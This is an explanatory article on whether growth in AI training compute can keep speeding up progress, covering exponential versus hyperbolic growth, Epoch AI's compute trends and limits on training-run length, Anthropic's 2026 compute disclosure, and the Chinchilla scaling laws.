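# Can growth in AI training compute sustain ever-faster progress, and what could slow it?

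## What does the hyper-acceleration argument claim?

Hyper-acceleration is the claim that AI capabilities will improve at an ever-rising rate until their curve is close to vertical. The usual case for it starts from computing power, which people in the field call "compute". Since 2020, AI companies have multiplied the compute that goes into training their leading models about fivefold a year. That is far faster than Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Written out in steps, the argument runs:

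1. The compute that goes into training leading models grows much faster than Moore's law.
2. More training compute makes more capable models.
3. The growth in training compute will continue.
4. Therefore capabilities will soon rise almost vertically.

The label "hyper-acceleration" has no single author or founding text. *The Decade of AI Super-Acceleration*, by the software usability specialist Jakob Nielsen, comes close; it summarises a longer forecast by the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, spoke in 2024 of a "hyper Moore's Law curve". Both Nielsen and Huang were discussing computing power at least as much as what AI can do with it, and most of the difficulty lies in getting from the first to the second. Someone who accepts all three premises has good reason to expect better models, but would need further support to expect the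 rate of improvement itself to keep rising.

### Operations, training runs and Moore's law

The models are neural networks, which combine a long list of adjustable numbers with an input, such as a text or an image, to produce an output. Training means adjusting the numbers until the outputs are good. All of this is arithmetic, and it is measured in FLOPs, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now heads Microsoft's AI division, imagines a room full of people with calculators in *The Exponential Compute Ramp* (2026), where each press of the equals key is one FLOP. If everyone on Earth pressed the key once a second, day and night, they would need about 22 days to match what one Nvidia GB300 chip does in a second.

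Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AI and Compute* showed how to count it, using AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model that set off the current era of AI. Passing one image through the network takes about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add pairs, or 1.5 billion operations. Training triples that, because the network must also work backwards from its errors to learn. Multiplying by 1.2 million training images and 90 passes through the whole collection gives a little under 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. OpenAI's researchers got nearly the same total from the hardware, which was two graphics chips running for five to six days at an assumed third of their rated speed. By Suleyman's figure, the largest models of 2025 took more than 10²⁶ FLOP, some two hundred million times as much.

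In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, it receives rewards for good answers or completed tasks. Training compute covers both stages, while inference compute is what a trained model uses when it answers or acts. People easily confuse the two because the same chips can do either job. In May 2026, for instance, Huang said that AI agents, which plan and use tools, need about a thousand times the computation of earlier generative AI, and that this change had come within two years. The transcript, Milken Institute's *Leading in the Age of AI* (2026), shows that he meant running such agents, so his claim could be true even if training runs had stopped growing.

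Training compute can grow faster than Moore's law because the law concerns a single chip. A company that wants more operations than a better chip provides can buy more chips and wire them together. OpenAI's researchers attributed the growth they measured mainly to this, along with a willingness to pay for it. Over five years, fivefold annual growth multiplies compute by 5⁵ = 3,125, while doubling every two years multiplies it by 2²·⁵, or about 5.7.

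### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

People confuse three kinds of growth when they talk about AI "taking off". In the formulas below, x is the level of whatever is growing, x₀ is its starting level, and t is time in years.

- **Linear growth** adds the same amount each year: x = x₀ + at.
- **Exponential growth** multiplies by the same factor each year: x = x₀gᵗ. For training compute, g is about 5. The level becomes enormous, but it is finite at every date.
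- **Hyperbolic growth** has a rate that rises with the level reached. The simplest case is x = x₀ / (1 − t/T), which runs to infinity at the finite date T.

The difference between exponential and hyperbolic growth can start very small. Exponential growth follows the rule dx/dt = kx, which means the yearly gain is a fixed proportion of the current level. Changing the rule to dx/dt = kx¹·¹ makes growth hyperbolic, because the proportional growth rate then rises by about a quarter with every tenfold rise in the level. Every series in the table starts at 1, and the hyperbolic column begins with the same growth rate as the exponential one but uses the exponent 1.1.

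| Year | Linear (add 4 a year) | Moore's law (double every 2 years) | Exponential (5× a year) | Hyperbolic (rate rises with level) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 1.4 | 5 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 25 | 49 |
| 3 | 13 | 2.8 | 125 | 731 |
| 4 | 17 | 4 | 625 | about 30,000 |
| 5 | 21 | 5.7 | 3,125 | about 12 million |

After one year an observer could hardly tell the last two columns apart. After five they differ by a factor of about 4,000, and the hyperbolic formula reaches infinity a little after its sixth birthday. No real quantity does that, of course. Something runs out first, and the formula stops describing the world. But a process that follows such a formula for even part of the way would produce the near-vertical curve that hyper-acceleration predicts. (A growth factor that simply climbed with the calendar, from 5 to 6 to 7, would also steepen the curve, though without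 any infinite date.)

Steady exponential growth produces a curve that only looks like this. Suppose someone plots training compute on an ordinary axis, where equal distances stand for equal amounts, and stops the chart at year T. The last year's gain, as a share of the level reached, is

(5ᵀ − 5ᵀ⁻¹) / 5ᵀ = 1 − 1/5 = 4/5.

On a linear chart of steady exponential growth, the final year's share of the height is the same whenever the chart ends. At 5× a year, the final year supplies four fifths of the height and the final two years supply 96%, so a ten-year chart looks almost flat for eight years and then rises steeply. Anyone who had drawn the chart five years earlier would have seen the same steep rise at the right-hand edge, and so will anyone who draws it five years later if the growth holds. For Moore's law, the final year supplies only 29%, so the curve bends more gently, but it too looks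 the same whenever it is drawn.

Nielsen uses a story about Covid-19 to show how steady exponential growth can feel sudden. In March 2020, he was due to speak at a conference in London and read that the city had 10 cases, then 20 a few days later, and 40 a few days after that. None of these numbers worried him, but by the date of the conference London had shut down. The doubling time in his story never changed; the cases became numerous enough to notice. The headline of an InvestorPlace investment newsletter from March 2026, *The AI Acceleration Curve Just Went Vertical*, fits a steady exponential just as well as a real change of pace.

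A logarithmic axis removes the illusion because equal distances on it stand for equal multiples (1, 10, 100, 1,000). Exponential growth appears as a straight line, which is steeper when growth is faster, and hyperbolic growth appears as a curve that bends upward. Only the upward bend shows acceleration in this sense.

### Who holds versions of the argument

The argument usually starts from OpenAI's 2018 analysis, which found that the compute behind the best-known AI results had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program of 2017. A later addendum estimated that this compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5× a year, compared with doubling roughly every two years from 1959 to 2012. OpenAI's researchers also held a cautious form of the other two premises. They wrote that in many areas more compute "seems to lead predictably to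 better performance", and they thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the growth in compute would stop soon, though they expected cost and physics to end it eventually. They considered rapid gains in capabilities likely enough to prepare for, but did not predict a vertical rise.

The 3.4-month doubling did not last. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times the compute of the 2012 model, which averages about 5.3× growth a year. Had the 3.4-month doubling continued for those eight years, the multiple would have been in the hundreds of millions. CSET argued that even the slower rate could not continue for long, because training was expensive, AI chips were scarce and very large training runs were hard to manage. Yet growth has stayed near fivefold a year since 2020, and *Training compute of frontier AI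 models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, found that Epoch's own earlier trend had held.

Huang's "hyper Moore's Law" is more modest than it sounds. In the transcript in Wallstreetcn's *Jensen Huang* (2024), he hopes to "double or triple performance every year at scale, not at chip", by redesigning chips, networks and software together. Over five years, that would multiply performance by between 32 and 243, well short of the 3,125× increase in training compute over five years at its recent growth rate. The Decoder reported a similar forecast from him of a 100,000-fold increase in a decade, or just over threefold a year. For a single chip, NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law* reports a thousandfold gain in inference performance over ten years, or a doubling every year. These are all constant rates, and they describe the performance of computers rather than the capability of the models that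 run on them.

Aschenbrenner's forecast, as Nielsen reports it, is more closely tied to capabilities because it uses "effective compute", which counts better methods as if they were extra chips. Raw compute grows a little over 3× a year and methods improve by about 3× a year, so effective compute grows about 10× a year, or 10,000× in four years. Between 2019 and 2023, an increase of about that size took AI from barely finishing a sentence to passing high-school exams. Aschenbrenner expected the same increase to bring it to the level of top human experts by 2027. The forecast therefore describes a steady pace, in which equal multiples of compute produce equally large jumps in capability over equal periods.

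Nielsen himself thinks compute cannot keep growing this fast, because the growth relies on changes that can happen only once. Investors have moved from spending little on AI to spending hundreds of billions, chip designers are picking up the easy gains from specialising in AI, and the field is going from attracting few of the best engineers to attracting most of them. He expects growth in raw compute to fall back towards the pace of Moore's law after the 2020s.

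Suleyman's April 2026 essay states all three premises with the least hedging. He writes that training compute has grown a trillionfold since 2010, from 10¹⁴ to over 10²⁶ FLOP, and that "if this trend continues, so does progress in AI". He then adds, "It will." He forecasts another 1,000× increase in effective compute by the end of 2028, and with it agents that can carry out projects lasting weeks or months.

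The forecast thousandfold rise in effective compute over the roughly 2.7 years from his essay to the end of 2028 means growth of about 12.6× a year. If he is counting raw operations, this is more than twice the recent rate of about 5×. If he is also counting efficiency gains, the forecast requires no acceleration. He cites research in which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves every eight months, a gain of 2.8× a year. Combined with fivefold growth in training compute, that gives about 14× a year, slightly more than his forecast requires. The arithmetic favours this second reading, although in one place he defines effective compute as the calculations a machine really performs, which favours the first.

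### Where a rising rate could come from

Writers who do expect the growth rate itself to rise mostly rely on a different mechanism, AI that does AI research. Better models speed up the work of making better models, so the growth rate depends on the level already reached, as hyperbolic growth requires. Aschenbrenner's forecast turns to this mechanism after 2027, when he imagines the equivalent of a million top researchers working on AI. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether such a loop could run on better software alone, with the stock of chips held fixed. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, thinks AI is already speeding up AI research dramatically. The subtitle of Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a rough, conditional projection that if the acceleration compounds, "the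 naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". Suleyman also takes the loop seriously, and Abhijith M B (2026), in *Really, really nervous*, reports him calling AI that improves AI a dangerous capability.

The strongest version of the hyper-acceleration argument therefore needs a premise that the four-step version leaves out. It assumes that growing compute will bring models to the point where they do much of the research, and that each improvement will then speed up the next. Without this premise, steady growth in compute would produce a rising rate of growth in ability only if the returns to compute improved as compute grew, which would be odd. If each tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed number of points to a capability score, and compute grows 5× a year, a tenfold increase takes about 1.4 years and the score rises in a straight line. If some measure of ability instead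 rises with the square root of compute, it grows exponentially, but at a constant rate of about 2.2× a year. The premise that more compute makes better models is compatible with both of these cases as well as with improving returns.

The premise that growth will continue is also open to doubt. The essay *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* compares AI to bacteria, which multiply exponentially until they reach the side of the dish. Growth under a limit follows an S-curve, whose early part looks just like an exponential. The essay predicts that AI will flatten near the level of human knowledge, for lack of compute, better algorithms and data. Its argument about compute relies too heavily on the slowing of Moore's law, since companies have been getting most of their growth in compute by buying more chips. A commenter on the essay accepted the S-curve but expected it to level off far above human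 ability. The height of the limit seems the right thing to debate, since everyone agrees that there is one and the comparison with bacteria doesn't show how high it is.

But buying more chips also has a limit. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. If the largest training runs grow 5× a year without lasting longer or using their chips better, the share of new capacity that one run takes must double every year, which can't continue indefinitely.

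The argument thus leaves these questions to evidence:

- How much of the fivefold growth comes from better chips, and how much from spending that somebody must keep multiplying?
- How large a gain in ability does each tenfold increase in compute buy, and does that gain shrink, hold or grow?
- Do measures of AI capability bend upward on a scale where steady progress would be a straight line? If they do, did training compute cause the bend?
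- Which runs short first: chips, electricity, data or money?
- When AI takes over more of AI research, does each improvement make the next one come sooner, or do the remaining improvements get harder to find at least as fast?

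## How fast is training compute growing, and what is the growth made of?

Training compute for leading language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026. The trend covers models that ranked among the five largest by compute, and it amounts to a roughly 10,000-fold increase over the whole period. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4× to 6× for the yearly rate. Over five years, the low end of that range compounds to a factor of about 1,000 and the high end to nearly 8,000.

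Individual models give a rough check on the trend. In a table of estimates Epoch AI published with an earlier version of the trend, OpenAI's GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020, and xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ in July 2025. That is a 1,600-fold rise in just over five years, or about 4.2× a year, near the lower end of the interval.

The growth rate doesn't seem to be rising. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI fitted several curves to the training compute of models that were among the ten largest when they came out. A hyperbolic curve, in which the growth rate keeps rising, did not fit better than an exponential in any of about a thousand resamplings of the data. In the better fits, growth slowed around 2018 to about 4.2× a year. Epoch tentatively suggests that early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the computers already available, so researchers could scale them up quickly until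 they needed large dedicated clusters. For the wider set of all notable models, the hyperbolic curve fit better in about a quarter of the resamplings, so Epoch could not rule out some acceleration.

### How researchers estimate a training run

The two methods that OpenAI's researchers used for AlexNet also work for language models. One counts the arithmetic. Each adjustable number in the model, or parameter, takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition for every token, which is a word or piece of a word. Training triples those two operations to six, so

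training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The other method starts from the hardware. According to Epoch AI, Meta used 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 72 days, and each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At full speed, they would have done 16,000 × 10¹⁵ × 72 × 86,400 operations, or almost exactly 10²⁶. The two results agree if the chips averaged a little under 40% of their rated speed, which is plausible because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from one another.

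Meta published the numbers that both methods need. Most leading companies now publish none of them, and a single gap can be enough to block an estimate. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a CSET paper that shares its title with OpenAI's analysis, could not work out the compute behind Megatron-Turing NLG. Its developers had reported how many chips they used but not for how long. (Epoch has since put it at 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP.)

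Outsiders have to estimate the training compute of closed models from prices, likely profit margins and whatever companies reveal. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After a disclosure by Anthropic in December 2026, he revised his guess in a thread that backslashN (2026) started in *backslashN's Shortform*. He now guesses that training used about half as much hardware, that the active part of the model has 450 billion parameters instead of 650 billion, and that the chips used 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones. The change in number format complicates comparisons in FLOP, because an 8-bit operation uses fewer chip resources than a 16-bit one but counts the same.

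Errors of this size affect the estimated growth rate less than the estimated amount of compute. If every estimate were double the true value, the trend would still be 5× a year. The trend would be too high if the estimates had become more inflated over time, which could happen as more of the largest models became closed. Epoch assumes that its errors have no such bias.

Models missing from the data may be a bigger problem. Epoch's table runs to September 2025 and includes GPT-4.5 (2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP) but not GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or any Claude 4 model. Its research summary, which links to polling data from July 2026, still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run. Growth of 4× to 5× a year from GPT-3 would have brought the largest run to between 1.5 × 10²⁷ and 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026, three to twelve times Grok 4. Either some company has trained a model at that scale without disclosing it, or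 the largest runs have fallen behind the trend.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

A company can raise training compute by using more chips, running them for longer or buying faster ones. Epoch AI estimated how quickly each factor has grown since 2018 for the largest models. The table applies those rates for three years to a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024.

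| Source of growth | Growth per year | Llama 3.1 405B | Three years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 16,000 | about 77,000 |
| Length of run | 1.53× | 72 days | about 258 days |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1 H100 | 2.8 H100s |
| Training compute | 3.65× | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

Multiplying the three rates gives 1.69 × 1.53 × 1.41 ≈ 3.65× a year. Epoch's direct measurement of total growth over the same period is about 4.2× a year. Epoch attributes the difference to gaps in its data, because it has all three figures for only some models. For those models, the product of the three figures grows about 4.3× a year. Companies may also have become better at keeping their chips busy, by about 1.1× a year, but that estimate is based on only 22 models.

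The sources of growth multiply together, so each one's share is calculated using logarithms. Using more chips accounts for about 40% of the growth, longer training runs for a third, and faster chips for just over a quarter. Among the five largest models, the share from using more chips is closer to half.

Chip speed grows 1.41× a year, which matches Moore's law. Nearly three quarters of the growth in training compute comes from companies using more chips for longer. By Epoch's figures, this makes the cost of training grow 3.5× a year.

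### Why runs cannot keep getting longer

In the example above, the run lasts eight and a half months by mid-2027. If a run would take longer than about that, a company does better to start it later.

Suppose that it wants to release a model on a fixed date. A longer run has to start earlier, and therefore with older chips and older training methods. Let L be the length of the run in years, and let g be the continuous rate at which chips and methods together improve. What the run achieves by the release date is then proportional to

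L × e^(−gL).

The first factor is the time spent computing, and the second is the penalty for starting early. The product is largest at L = 1/g, where its slope, (1 − gL)e^(−gL), is zero. Epoch AI estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by 3× a year, and that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35× a year. That makes g = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.4, so the best length is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

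Epoch's 90% interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months. By the same formula, a twelve-month run still achieves 94% of the maximum, while a two-year run achieves less than half. So a company loses little by training for a year, but it can't keep lengthening its runs year after year.

The training time of the largest language models has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020, somewhat slower than the 1.53× Epoch found for the period since 2018. At that pace, training runs would reach the limit around May 2027. The date is uncertain because the estimate rests on 38 models, and its interval extends from August 2025 to September 2029.

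If training compute is growing 5× a year and longer runs contribute 1.4× of that, growth would fall to 5 / 1.4, or about 3.6× a year, once runs stop getting longer. Over five years, compute would grow about 580× instead of 3,125×. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster, if chipmakers can supply them. They can also spread one run over several sites, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* cites Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 as models trained across several clusters.

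Faster progress in training methods would lower the limit on the length of training runs. If methods improved 6× a year, the top of Epoch's range, instead of 3×, the best length for a run would drop to under six months. AI that speeds up research on training methods would therefore give companies a reason to shorten their training runs, even as it made each operation more effective.

### Are the best models the biggest runs?

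On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some "that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. As backslashN notes, he later clarified that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

Epoch estimates that Grok 4, released in July 2025, took at least five times as much training compute as some Claude models that pushed the frontier in 2026. Those Claude models did better than Grok 4, because pushing the frontier meant beating every model from the year before.

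The disclosure also shows how far one leading company's training runs have fallen below the trend. In early 2025 Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, though later models would be much bigger. The software developer Simon Willison quoted the exchange on his blog. Epoch estimates that the model took 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Eighteen months of fivefold annual growth would have multiplied that by 11, to nearly 4 × 10²⁶. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used at most three times as much training compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

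Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, reports Kaplan's view that methods have improved so fast that they now account for most of the growth in models' ability, and that pretraining loss is a much better guide to a model's ability than the size of its training run. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one run.

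Anthropic still needs a lot of computing power. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning all use it. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's bill for compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A figure for one training run leaves out the many smaller runs the company needed to learn how to do it.

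McCandlish also said "most", so, as Nesov points out, Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If they did, the best Claude models may still be the ones with the biggest training runs. Other companies may also need more compute for the same result. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), another Chinese report, Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

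The models trained with the most compute are probably the best among those one company makes at one time with one set of methods. Training compute fails as a way to rank models from different companies or years. The 5× trend describes the largest training runs, and a company can evidently lead in ability without having one of them. Lawmakers have also relied on the link between compute and ability. California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶ FLOP as a threshold for regulating frontier models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵, even though it expects the change to cover more of its own models.

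### How earlier forecasts have fared

In January 2022, Lohn and Musser extended the 3.4-month doubling time for training compute that OpenAI had found in 2018, to see how long anyone could afford it. They started from GPT-3, which would have cost at least $1.65 million to train at Google's cloud prices. On that trend, a single training run would cost over $450 million by the end of 2021, a larger share of the economy than the Apollo programme took each year by October 2024, and more than the entire US GDP by June 2026. Even if the compute that a dollar buys doubled every two years, that last date would be delayed by only eleven months.

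Lohn and Musser found a similar problem with chips. By the end of 2025, a single model on the trendline would have needed every AI chip in every data centre for three years. Splitting a model across thousands of chips also caused congestion in the data traffic between them, and some experts doubted that anyone could manage this at much larger scales. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and might have broken already.

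They were right about that trendline. It predicted a model of just over a million petaFLOPS-days, or about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, by the end of 2021. The first model in Epoch's table to exceed that size is Grok 3, from February 2025, more than three years later. By the time Grok 4 came out, the trendline was roughly a thousand times too high.

But they also expected developers to settle for "more modest increases in compute" and turn towards better methods and specialised applications. Instead, compute kept growing by around 5× a year. They estimated that a hypothetical GPT-4 a hundred times larger than GPT-3 would take at least 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The real GPT-4, released 14 months later, had a different design, but Epoch estimates that it took about half that much compute. Traffic between chips did not stop the growth either. The forecast that better methods would account for more of the progress looks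 stronger after McCandlish's disclosure, although this happened while compute was still growing fast.

In 2024, two and a half years after CSET's forecast, Epoch studied whether training compute could keep growing about 4× a year until 2030. At that rate, the largest training run in 2030 would use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about as far beyond GPT-4 in compute as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2. Epoch estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030.

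| Constraint | What Epoch expected by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, spread across the US | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | the equivalent of 20 to 400 million H100s for training | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | the minimum time for each training step | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

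Epoch expected power to run short first, then chips. It based its power estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is about 5,000 times larger, but Epoch expected chips to become 4× more energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to save another 2×, and longer runs to spread the work over 3× as much time. Together, these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts. Tripling Llama's 72-day run gives 216 days, which is within the nine-month limit.

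Latency is the least familiar of the four constraints. A model learns in steps, and each step takes time because signals must pass through the network and back. Developers can process more text in each step, but past a certain amount the model learns little from the extra text. The number of steps that fit into a run therefore limits its useful size, however many chips the company owns. Epoch's range for this limit lies well above 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, so latency should not limit training runs this decade.

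Epoch's forecast of what is physically possible has held up well so far. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has an estimated capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. If its owner used all of it for one 8.6-month training run, at the efficiency Meta achieved with Llama 3.1, the run would use about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is already within the range Epoch gave for a single campus in 2030.

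It is harder to judge how large the runs that companies carry out will be. Getting from Grok 4 to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030 requires growth of only 3× a year, slower than the 3.6× that would remain once runs stop getting longer. But if no run has passed Grok 4 by the end of 2026, compute would have to grow about 4.5× a year over the following four years. Epoch's study left open whether developers would choose to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on this, and Anthropic's small runs suggest one reason they might not. Nesov now guesses that the large pretraining run Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Before the disclosure, he had expected 6 × 10²⁷ for a frontier model of that year.

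## What does each tenfold increase in compute buy?

At the recent pace of fivefold growth a year, the compute used in the largest training runs grows tenfold about every 17 months. Researchers can estimate the effect on pretraining from scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that link a model's loss or performance to its compute, size or data. Each tenfold increase removes roughly a third of the loss that training can still remove. People disagree about whether that is a lot.

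### From compute to loss

A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its pretraining loss is the average of −ln(p) over text it had not seen, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 3 means p was typically about 1 in 20, and a loss of 2 means about 1 in 7.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models of very different sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, on web text for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). When model size was well chosen for each amount of compute, loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplied loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. The trend showed no sign of flattening at the top of their range, though they pointed out that it must flatten before loss reaches zero.

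"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers accordingly built huge models over the next two years and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models at DeepMind for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and concluded that this advice was wrong. The earlier experiments had used the same learning-rate schedule, which sets how strongly a model adjusts its parameters as training goes on, for runs of every length. That made short runs look worse than they needed to. When the schedule matched the length of each run, it was best to increase model size and training text in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in compute.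 The team tested this with Chinchilla, a model that used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher but had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and trained on over four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tasks, and by more than 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects.

They summarised their experiments in one formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

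- L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the floor. Even an ideal model would have this much loss, because text is partly unpredictable.
- A/N^a is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- B/D^b is the extra loss that comes from limited training on a limited amount of text.
- A, B, a and b are positive constants fitted to the experiments. The exponents a and b set how quickly each term shrinks.

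Only the last two terms can shrink, and their sum is the reducible loss. Its relation to compute follows from the rule that training compute C is about 6ND.

1. With compute fixed, a 1% larger model must train on about 1% less text. The larger size cuts A/N^a by about a per cent of itself, and the missing text raises B/D^b by about b per cent of itself.
2. At the best split these two changes cancel, so a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b. The terms therefore stay in the same proportion at every budget and must shrink by the same factor.
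3. Now let compute grow tenfold, with model size growing by a factor n and data by a factor d. Then nd = 10, and n^a = d^b because the terms shrink equally. Solving the two equations gives n = 10^(b/(a+b)).
4. Each term, and so their sum, shrinks by a factor of n^a = 10^(ab/(a+b)).

The reducible loss, L − E, is proportional to C^(−ab/(a+b)). With the 2022 constants, ab/(a+b) is 0.155, so a tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by 30%, since 10^(−0.155) is 0.70.

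Those constants were slightly off. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours on a published chart, then fitted the formula again. The 2022 constants implied that a model the size of Chinchilla should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla was trained on 20, in line with the other two methods Hoffmann's team used. The new fit also gives about 20. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the error arose because their fitting program had stopped too early.

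| | 2022 fit | 2024 re-fit |
|---|---|---|
| Floor E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Exponent for model size, a | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| Exponent for data, b | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Exponent for compute, ab/(a+b) | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Reducible loss removed by 10× compute | 30% | 34% |
| Compute needed to halve reducible loss | 88× | 49× |

The advice to grow model size and training text together has held up better than the constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) changed the original analysis in several ways and still reached the same advice. Companies now depart from this advice when they want a model that is cheap to run. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. A larger model could have reached the same loss with less training compute, but it would have cost more to run.

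### Steady progress at a multiplying price

The 2024 formula gives these losses for a well-balanced training run:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Reducible part | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 2.03 | 0.215 | |
| 10²⁴ | 1.96 | 0.143 | 0.072 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.91 | 0.095 | 0.048 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.88 | 0.063 | 0.032 |
| 10²⁷ | 1.86 | 0.042 | 0.021 |

Each row uses ten times as much compute as the one above it but reduces loss by only about two thirds as much. Each tenfold increase still removes the same proportion of the remaining reducible loss. The logarithm of reducible loss therefore falls in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and also against time if compute grows exponentially. When compute grows fivefold a year, about a quarter of the remaining reducible loss disappears each year. To remove another quarter next year, a company needs a training run five times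 the size of this year's, and the year after that it needs one 25 times the size of this year's.

Without that multiplication, progress slows quickly. In *The Race to Efficiency*, Lu (2025) calculated how long it would take to cut loss by 32% with a fixed supply of electricity, using an exponent close to Kaplan and colleagues' 0.05. If chips and software never improve, each year adds the same amount of compute and the reduction takes about 3,000 years. If efficiency doubles every two years, it takes about 20 years, and by Lu's formula, doubling every six months shortens that to about six years.

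So the scaling law does not imply that progress will speed up. Measured losses, such as those Anthropic published in 2026, can fall faster than the law predicts because they also reflect better methods.

The table also extrapolates the law a long way. Hoffmann and colleagues ran their fixed-budget tests at up to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the last row is more than 300,000 times that. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises treating a scaling law as a local empirical model, because different experiments produce different slopes.

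### The scaling paradox

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that the smooth curves relating AI performance to compute show "poor but predictable scaling". When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, it published a chart of accuracy on a mathematics competition rising in a straight line against compute on a logarithmic axis. Each equal gain in accuracy therefore required multiplying the compute by the same factor. Computer scientists usually read that pattern as a sign of brute force, such as trying every possible answer in turn.

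Kaplan and colleagues' law looks even worse when Ord restates it in terms of accuracy. If accuracy is the reciprocal of loss, the compute required rises as the 20th power of accuracy, so doubling accuracy takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. The resources a practical algorithm needs rarely rise faster than the third power of any quantity. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times the compute of the model before. The improvement impressed people, but in most other fields they would expect at least a perceptible improvement from 70 times the resources, and would worry if the next one needed another 70-fold increase. Ord adds that better methods reduce the compute required by a constant factor but don't make it rise less steeply.

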